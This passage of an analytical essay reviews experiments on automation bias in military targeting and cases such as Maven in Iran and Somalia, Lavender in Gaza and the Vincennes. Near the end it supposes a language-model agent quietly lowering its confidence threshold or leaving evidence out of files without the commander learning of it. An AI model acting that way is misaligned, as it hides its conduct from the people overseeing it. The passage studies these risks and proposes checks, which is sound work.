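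Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups, at about 45%, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't help them accept good advice. The figures don't support this. The percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. If so, both groups would have rejected right advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, so the experiment provides little evidence of how common aversion is. Aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988 shot down an airliner that their ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

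The comparison also does not show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and chatbots had spread widely in between. The cadets were Americans, while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. Fewer than half of the cadets invited volunteered. Kahn and colleagues leave the cause open. An academy could measure the effect of its AI course by randomly choosing which cadets take it first and testing everyone before the others start.

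### A robot that disagreed at random

Ordinary volunteers did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight grey aerial-style images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

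When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about firing. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. It would have fallen to about 46% if they had reversed the same share of answers at random, so they were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. Those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to their decisions.

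The gap between these participants and the cadets is smaller than it looks, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the advice disagreed with the participant. Random advice on a question with two answers disagrees with people half the time, so a fair comparison requires roughly doubling the switching rates in the table. Even with the higher set of figures, doubling gives about 46% for the public and 28% for the cadets.

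The rest of the gap may be due to how easily participants could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could see the features they needed to judge the answer for themselves. In the robot experiment the symbol had disappeared, so they could compare the machine's confident advice only with a fading memory. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but keeping the evidence on the screen while the user considers the advice would be a simple precaution. A commander who could replay the video of the lorry would depend less on her memory of it.

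Holbrook and colleagues wanted participants to feel that the stakes were grave and to remain unsure of the truth, but didn't try to reproduce how armed forces identify targets. Participants never learned whether the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless. That lack of feedback is realistic, since an officer may not find out for weeks, if ever, what a missile hit.

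### Labels on a gunner's screen

In experiments by UNSW Canberra, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, officer cadets seemed to take little notice of software. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team, and used a mouse to aim and shoot at people in filmed scenes. In one scene, someone in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had a correct label like those recognition software produces, some had an incorrect label, and some had no label. The researchers counted a cadet's decision as correct if the cadet shot a person who produced a gun or rifle, or spared a person who did not.

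In the first round, 54 cadets watched 12 clips each, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed labels. They darkened and blurred it, tested another 27 cadets, and again found no significant effect. In the blurred clips, 69.4% of decisions were right with a correct label, 72.2% with an incorrect label and 66.7% with no label. (The report gives these figures for the cabin scene, but they average out at the overall accuracy for both scenes.)

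"No significant effect" means that chance could easily have produced the differences, not that labels have no effect. Each of those three percentages rests on about 108 decisions. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95% margin of about 12 points on the difference between correct and incorrect labels. The results are therefore compatible with correct labels raising accuracy by nine points relative to incorrect ones, and with their lowering it by 15. The experiment could have missed an effect of either size, and either would matter to an army. For a uniformed person with a rifle in blurred footage, the researchers' model put accuracy at 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with none, but even that difference wasn't significant. Wrong labels are unlikely to help anyone, so this 17-point gap is probably due to chance, which suggests that chance variation in the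 experiment was large.

The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, because half the labels were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. This doesn't tell us how the same cadets would treat software that was right 95% of the time. The researchers suggest making the labels 80% reliable in future tests.

More cadets said an incorrect label had affected their decision for the worse when the footage was blurred (45%) than when it was clear (34%), but their choices didn't show this difference. They were also overwhelmingly confident that they had decided correctly, even when they hadn't.

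The report concludes that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. It states that in clear footage they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% when they should have fired. This conclusion conflicts with the researchers' own model, which estimates that cadets correctly spared a uniformed person with a camera only 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage.

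The chart's caption resolves the conflict by showing that the results are divided by what the cadets did, not by what they should have done. So the cadets were right in 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot. The overall accuracy confirms this reading. Half the clips called for a shot, so if the report's text were correct, accuracy in clear footage would have been 82.5%, midway between the two figures, but it was 77.6%. On the caption's reading, cadets fired in about 68% of the clear clips, and more than nine in ten of their errors were shots at unarmed people.

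The cadets were too quick to shoot, and an army that relied on the report's text might train its gunners in the wrong direction. Most of the errors came from the cabin scene, where the researchers used an oddly shaped camera because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects. A drilling rig that looks like a launcher poses the same problem. The model estimated the effect of labels on armed and unarmed people together, so it doesn't show whether a correct label on the camera stopped anyone from firing, which would be the study's most useful result for a designer.

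### Advice about what matters

A machine can advise people about values as well as about facts, such as whether an aircraft is friendly. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, November 2025) reported on 62 American cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

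Each cadet then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war. At one extreme, all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about six million deaths in total. At the other, all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live, with about four million deaths. The cadets made a first choice, then chose again after their assistant gave them written advice to minimise total deaths. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and they chose a third time.

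Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the first piece of advice, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the second. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice. Almost the same share of cadets changed their choice when advised by the robot (49%) as when advised by the human assistant (48%), but the groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

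No group made the three choices without advice, so the results are not enough to conclude that a machine can persuade future officers to sacrifice civilians. Some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The advice to protect civilians also always came last, and most cadets had leaned that way at first, so the second change may reflect their original views more than the new advice. Still, nearly half the cadets revised a judgement about millions of lives without learning any new facts. The law leaves such judgements to the commander, who could not later check her decision against a known correct answer to see whether the software had misled her.

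Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time. A tool that lists several options, as French and Lindsay propose, could do this.

Some of the cadets with robot assistants wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but as a group they changed their minds about as often as those with human assistants. Surveys of what soldiers think of AI may therefore not show how they would respond to its advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) describes a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, conducted in October 2023, about using AI in strategic decisions. The officers judged imaginary systems whose features varied at random, which let him estimate how much each feature mattered (a conjoint survey). They trusted AI more if it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight.

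These senior officers are much harder to recruit than cadets, and Lushenko takes their answers as evidence against the view that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But officers who favour human control in a questionnaire may still accept a bad recommendation when they are tired. The survey is a better guide to which systems they would be willing to adopt than to how well they would use them. Testing how well they would use them would require giving experienced officers a task like the aircraft test, which Kahn and colleagues also recommend.

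### Fewer buttons

A designer can influence people without recommending anything, by limiting what they can choose. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a civilian delivery drone in ten short videos. Near the end of each, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action such as climbing or landing. The screen listed six actions. One group could choose any of them, while for the other groups a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one.

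In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one available action made significantly more correct decisions than everyone else, but they also felt significantly less responsible. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in either respect. Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in this, because armies and companies put people in charge of machines partly so that somebody is responsible. In this experiment, the restrictions improved decisions only when they left people no choice.

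The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because participants with one available action, which was always the right one, could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. According to an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), when the researchers left two or four actions available, they kept the wrong ones that people had picked most often in a previous study. The AI had therefore removed the mistakes that few people would have made.

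A better system might do the reverse. In the lorry case, it could grey out a large bomb that would destroy the neighbouring houses, but still let the commander use a smaller missile, check a second camera angle or wait. That could prevent a serious mistake while leaving her a real choice. The experiment didn't test this kind of restriction, so the dilemma may be avoidable.

Responses to the tenth video show how feeling responsible can differ from being responsible. No participant could have saved the drone, however many buttons they had. If blame requires control, none of them was to blame for the crash, yet people with several buttons, who seemed to have a choice, felt more responsible for it than people with one.

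People can also feel less responsible than they are. A commander can refuse a strike even if it is the only option on her screen. If she approves it without examining it and later feels like a bystander, the victims' families can still blame her.

An interface can easily make operators feel responsible without giving them control. A ministry could, for example, add a second button that nobody would sensibly press. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which would make it easier to scapegoat the operator. Asking operators whether they feel responsible is therefore a poor test of an interface. A better test would be whether they could have learned that the advice was wrong and done something useful about it.

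Feeling less free may still affect how people work. In *Give Me a Choice*, participants with one available action found the task less meaningful than those with two or six, and the difference in how free they felt grew during the experiment. The same paper describes a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants its decision. Some began to manipulate the data to regain influence over the result. If intelligence analysts felt similarly shut out, they might adjust their confidence ratings to get the recommendation they wanted, which would mislead everyone who later used those ratings.

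### Does it help to explain the advice or to judge first?

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about an output and check it independently. The review also found that explanations, which many designers hope will stop people from following bad advice, could make misplaced trust more likely when they were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI.

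This favours the comparison between sensors in Koch's design over the heatmap, because a user may find the heatmap's colours reassuring without learning anything new about the lorry.

Improving the software can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still lead to fewer mistakes overall. Suppose one program is wrong 20% of the time and its wary users catch half the errors, while a better one is wrong 2% of the time and its trusting users catch only a tenth. Mistakes remain in 10% of cases with the first program and 1.8% with the second. But users of the better program contribute very little, and they may be unprepared if an enemy finds a way to fool it.

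Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result. Lushenko cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as finding that people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone.

Recording one's own view before seeing the machine's isn't enough to stop people from deferring to it. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and still reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed. The aircraft, robot and moral-advice experiments can't show whether recording a view first helps at all, because everybody in them did so. Holding back good advice can also lead to worse decisions. *Give Me a Choice* describes an experiment by de Vreede and colleagues in which people who always saw mostly accurate AI support did better than people who could choose whether to reveal it, perhaps because those with the choice used the support less.

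A proper test would randomly assign officers to see the advice before or after they judge, use software that is usually right, and include a few errors that a careful person could detect. Until someone runs that test, the best argument for having commanders judge first is that it leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the advice. If the log also records what they looked at afterwards and what changed their minds, an inquiry has much more evidence than a bare approval would provide.

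## Who judges when software finds and ranks the targets?

Wartime strikes are harder to study than laboratory experiments, in which researchers know which advice was wrong. Outsiders often can't find out whether software played any part in a strike. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), even the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. The evidence from operations therefore consists mostly of totals, officials' remarks, interviews and investigations of a few deaths.

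### A thousand targets in a day

In exercises with the Maven platform, about 20 people matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS reports that in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

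These totals count targets struck, whether or not software found them. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude suggested "hundreds of targets", supplied their coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Armed forces also list fixed sites such as airfields long before a war. People may have studied a target struck on the first day for weeks, or hardly at all. Foreign Policy In Focus states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from finding the target to passing on the order.

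Sources document the speed of the campaign well, but not the quality of the checking. Defense One (2026) warns that the Pentagon's push for faster AI could overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data. CSIS is more optimistic and thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because it makes reviewing the software's labels quick and simple. But quick reviews can be careless, and neither account reports how many labels reviewers rejected.

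### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian counts of the dead range from 155 to over 175, and most of the victims were pupils or teachers. Foreign Policy In Focus reported in mid-2026 that an initial American military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, but that the Pentagon had released no final public conclusion.

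None of these accounts establishes whether AI chose the school. Because Maven is widely used, the target probably passed through it at some stage, but that doesn't settle who or what first put the building on a list, how old the information was, whether a program ranked the building, or whether anybody looked at a recent picture. Some people suspected Claude, but Lawfare links this speculation to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon a few days earlier, and the quarrel is not evidence of how the target was selected.

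The possible causes need different remedies. If an old file listed the building as military, the software may have passed on a human mistake, and a reviewer with a current picture could have caught it. If an image program misread the building, the developers would need to find out which other buildings it misreads. Lawfare argues that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. This seems right as a judgement on the Pentagon, which has to explain its checks either way. But the Pentagon can't fix the right check until it knows which one failed, and outsiders can't tell whether it has fixed the right one.

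### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In Gaza, the main dispute is about what the human reviewers did. Israel's army boasted that its "target factory" had completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, or about 440 a day, according to Just Security. In just over two months it had struck about 25,000, more than four times as many as in any earlier Gaza war. Israel ran out of targets in those wars, but AI has largely removed this limit, in Just Security's view. Gospel, the system that proposes buildings as targets, is part of the change.

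Lavender, which scores people, caused more alarm. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A sample check had reportedly found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the person was a man. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that army rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

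Both accounts could be true, because the army described its rules while the officers described what they did. The officers were anonymous, and the army stood to benefit from its own account. Records of how long each file stayed open and what the reviewer looked at would be better evidence than either account.

If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second review was close to worthless. Checking that the target was a man would catch an error if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a man. *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, an article published by Georgia Tech (2026), describes Lavender and Gospel as decision-support systems because humans ultimately make the decisions. A human would still make the decision in a 20-second review, but only in the sense that the commander who saw "92%" and pressed the button made one.

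The army also argues that such systems make its attacks more precise. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* counters that they have sped up both the war and civilian deaths, though it doesn't treat AI as the only cause. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "precise", because a bomb can hit exactly the house it was aimed at even if the wrong man was put on the target list.

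### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, which records civilian harm, has tried to compare the war in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. Its analysis covers the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the software reached an American base there. Shabibi (2026) published the analysis in *Maven's dawn* jointly with The Intercept, which ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, so the two articles are a single source. The first three rows below are figures reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

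| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

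The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference is about 6 percentage points. If each strike is treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is roughly 11 points either way, so chance alone could explain the difference. The death counts are also minimums from a country where reporting is difficult, and they would change if more or less news got out.

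The larger difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that before then, American forces could usually target suspected members of the armed group Al Shabaab only if they threatened the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they judged to be a member. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

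Strikes were increasing before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that first year. The "before" period in the Airwars analysis also includes about nine months under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the two-year "after" period would hold the rules roughly constant, though it would leave few strikes to compare.

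Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used the software, or how well it worked. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven reports that the first models detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, but the models may have done better in Somalia, since developers had trained them on footage from there. Some of the extra strikes may still be due to Maven, since its purpose is to find more targets faster.

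Shabibi's conclusion is more careful than The Intercept's headline. He finds no evidence that AI reduced harm, and accepts that the Pentagon's secrecy makes AI's role nearly impossible to establish. Palantir told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either, because nobody knows how many people the same strikes would have killed without the software.

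### An airliner over the Gulf

People can also make mistakes when the machine's output is correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. US Navy investigators concluded that stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack may have played a major part.

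The system displayed measurements, and the crew turned them into a false account before reporting to the captain. It never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so he had no such identification to overrule. Writers on algorithm aversion often cite this case as a crew rejecting a machine that was right, which simplifies it slightly. A program that raised an alarm whenever a spoken report contradicted the recorded altitude might have saved the passengers.

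The case is good evidence that more human interpretation does not always make an attack safer. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) lists other American errors, including the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. These examples do not show how often such errors occur. Comparing Maven with the staffs it replaced would require knowing how often each was wrong in similar conditions, and no such figures are public for Iran, Gaza or Somalia.

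### How many minutes for each target?

The time available to judge each file is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each works, divided by the number of files they open, so it can't be calculated from the number of targets alone. No official source gives the number of reviewers in the Iran war, so the table below uses invented numbers. It assumes that everyone spends a full 12-hour shift on reviews and that one person handles each file. The last column assumes that reviewers reject two proposals for every target they approve.

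| Reviewers | 1,000 files in a day | 3,000 files in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to compare two recent images of an airfield, but it is probably not enough to work out who lives in a block of flats. Averages also obscure the cases that matter most, because a reviewer may have a week to assess a bunker and three minutes to assess a lorry.

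Still, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take fewer people than the figure suggests. At half an hour per target, the work comes to 500 hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. An army could assign that many reviewers and keep nearly all of the staff savings that Maven promises. At the 440 targets a day that Israel announced, 20 reviewers working the same shifts would have had just over half an hour for each. Lavender's list of people was separate from those targets, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that if reviews took 20 seconds, the cause was how the army organised them rather than the number of targets.

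Extra reviewers don give a commander more time if she has to approve every strike herself. She still has 43 seconds for each target, with no breaks (first row of the table). She can delegate some of the approvals, or she can rely on the reviewers' assessments, in which case they do most of the judging.

### Does the approver still judge anything?

More review time helps only if the reviewer can find something the software got wrong or left out. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

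An attack in Syria in 2019 shows how software can determine which targets a commander considers. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was focused on it. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who said he was being driven home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians.

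Davidovic (2026) turns this into a general objection in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* She is concerned with agents built on large language models, which take an aim in ordinary English, plan their own steps, query databases and sensors, examine the results and try again. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent could find that three cameras had each recorded a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes, and send a drone to look more closely. Older fusion software needs somebody to program in advance what it should look for.

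Davidovic starts from the minimal requirement that human judgement must help explain and justify what happened. It isn't enough that the attack would not have taken place without a person's approval. The aim of the operation and the data used to pick out the target mainly explain why a force struck that target and not another. If an agent interprets the aim and also gathers, sorts and interprets the data, the person at the end only reasons about what the agent has selected. Davidovic concludes that insisting on a final signature is little more than "window-dressing", and that using such agents for data fusion in lethal operations is incompatible with the requirement of human judgement.

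She compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the murder and owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent man. Although the prosecutor filed the charge, anyone explaining the mistake would look at what the officer withheld.

The comparison is persuasive, but the officer in it is human. It shows that whoever prepares the file has great power over the decision, as did the crew who misinformed the captain of the Vincennes. Many legal systems require the police to hand over evidence that favours the suspect. As a similar remedy, an army could require its software to search for signs that a target is civilian and to show them first.

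The objection also treats the choice of which lorry to examine and the choice of whether to fire at it as one. If software sorts through a thousand lorries and shows the commander one, she can't explain why she is looking at that lorry, but she may still have her own reasons for firing at it. When the drillers' families ask why she killed their relatives, they are asking mainly about the decision to fire. Her reasons can be a real part of the answer if she had a way to find evidence against the software's flag, for example from an officer who knew the drilling firm.

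So the objection is strongest when everything the commander can consult has passed through the same program. That could easily happen with the agents Davidovic describes, because they choose which sensor to use next, when to involve a person and how much confidence is enough. An agent with a record of tree shade altering a vehicle's colour might accept a lower confidence the next time, and the commander might never learn that the threshold had changed. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's forces, puts a human-approval gate between its agents and any weapon, and requires each recommendation to come with a justification traceable to the sources consulted. This would help her check the sources the agents used, but it wouldn't show her any they had failed to consult.

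It is unclear how far the argument applies to the operations of 2026. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's data-fusion platform, runs on a language-model agent, and the published accounts of the Iran war don't show that an agent decided what planners saw. She also accepts that human judgement can reduce the risks of simpler object-recognition software. But her concern is realistic, because the Pentagon plans to use agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to its January 2026 AI strategy, which she quotes.

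### Agency shared between people and machines

The objection assumes that interpretation has moved from people to machines. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, doubts that their roles can be separated neatly. Military planners like to divide tasks between people and machines according to what each does best, but Bode argues that adding a machine changes what the people do and creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of attention in those who monitor it. She calls the result distributed agency, meaning that the capacity to choose and act comes from the interaction between people and machines and belongs to neither alone. The balance between them varies with the arrangement.

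On this view, the question of who judged may have no single answer. A vehicle appears on the screen because a developer chose the training pictures, a model matched a shape, an official set the minimum score and an analyst zoomed in. Bode warns that the person at the end of this process may still look like the main decision-maker after losing most of their influence, which is the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Bode does not say that machines share the blame.

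Bode suggests that giving machines a larger role may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. Davidovic's argument challenges that distinction, because the way software processes data can determine which targets are nominated. The distinction probably works for converting file formats or matching map coordinates, but it works much less well for deciding that two conflicting reports describe the same convoy.

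### Judging before and after the attack

Defenders of these systems can reply that people also exercise judgement before and after they approve a target. They decide what a system may look for and where, test it, authorise it and review what it did. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide that Bode's team wrote with 49 participants from different fields, divides a system's life into nine stages, from pre-development to retirement. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what the system will do, to decide in good time, and to act in a way that can affect how people use it. A tester who discovers that a program confuses drilling rigs with launchers, and gets it banned from industrial districts, has agency under this definition.

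That tester's judgement would be part of the reason the drillers were still alive. If a minister had approved the software because of its overall error rate, that judgement would explain only why the software was in use. So the reply succeeds only if the earlier judgements bear on the particular attack, at least by settling what should happen in cases of that kind.

Davidovic doubts that they can. An agent breaks an order down into smaller goals and revises them as circumstances and its memory change, so neither the developer's intention nor the commander's may explain what it did. This is a serious problem for loosely worded orders such as "maintain air superiority", but less so for fixed limits. If separate, ordinary code prevents the system from nominating targets in a certain district, the agent's memory makes no difference, and Davidovic herself recommends safeguards that no language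 model interprets. Such limits preserve some human responsibility, as Wood argued about weapons, but only for dangers that somebody foresaw.

Anyone who makes this reply must also show that the system in use still behaves like the one the testers approved. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals without step-by-step instructions and adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Testers therefore need to examine an agent together with the sensors and services it can use, and repeat this when any of them changes. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, the difficulty lies less in designing or first assessing decision-support systems than in using them, because the volume and speed of their output make it harder to comply with the law. A certificate issued two years ago cannot show whether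 staff at a headquarters have since started to accept the system's flags within seconds.

Reviews after an attack have to lead to corrections. In the Maven exercises Probasco describes, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The software went through a development and testing cycle every 90 days. Bode (2026) told a United Nations meeting in June that armed forces need channels like this for users to challenge outputs and reach the system's developers. Otherwise, she argued, control becomes nominal, because people seem to be in charge but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do the job.

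The record of real strikes is much less encouraging. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes a strike that the military later admitted had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. An American official had spoken openly about using computer vision to look for threats. If the military still can't tell whether a given strike involved AI, it can't work out how often the software contributes to mistakes, and the part of the reply about review fails. Recording whether each strike involved AI would cost little compared with the rest of the system.

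Supervising the agent while it works is harder. Davidovic thinks that people could keep up only with the help of another AI, and would then be judging that AI instead of the target. But an army could check whether the agent leaves things out without following every step. Each day, it could pick 50 files at random, including some that the agent had discarded, and have analysts rebuild them from the original data. If the agent had omitted something important from 5% of the files, and the analysts recognised every omission, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be about 40%, and finding one might take several days. The check wouldn't protect the people in that day's other files, but the army could use the results to decide whether to keep trusting the agent.

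### Commanders have always had staffs

Commanders also relied on filtered information long before computers. Intelligence officers read the reports, decided which ones mattered and summarised them, and few people concluded that the general wasn't really making the decision. The Georgia Tech article, whose author was an intelligence officer in the US Navy, argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. If so, a commander's judgement needn't be any less real when software does some of the filtering.

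This is a good reply to the view that filtering alone destroys judgement, but to answer Davidovic, it has to show that a commander can question the software at least as well as she can question her staff. A commander knows which of her officers exaggerate. They can tell her, without being asked, that something looks odd, and she can discipline one who hides a doubt. Their mistakes also differ, so one officer may catch what another missed.

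Software doesn't get tired, can keep a complete log, and won't understate uncertainty to please a superior unless its training has rewarded similar behavior. But every headquarters that uses the same version may make the same mistake at the same time. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, and in March 2026 the Pentagon gave the platform long-term status in its budget.

The small number of people left in the targeting cell also matters. Many of the 2,000 people in the Iraq-war cell were probably not judging anything. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS recalls people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and Maven's first director estimated that analysts had only about 3 per cent of their time left for analysis. If that figure applied to the whole cell, which is a generous assumption, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. A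 cell of 20 could do at most a third as much, even if the software did all the collecting. An army would need about 60 people to keep the old amount of human analysis, which is still 97 per cent fewer than before.
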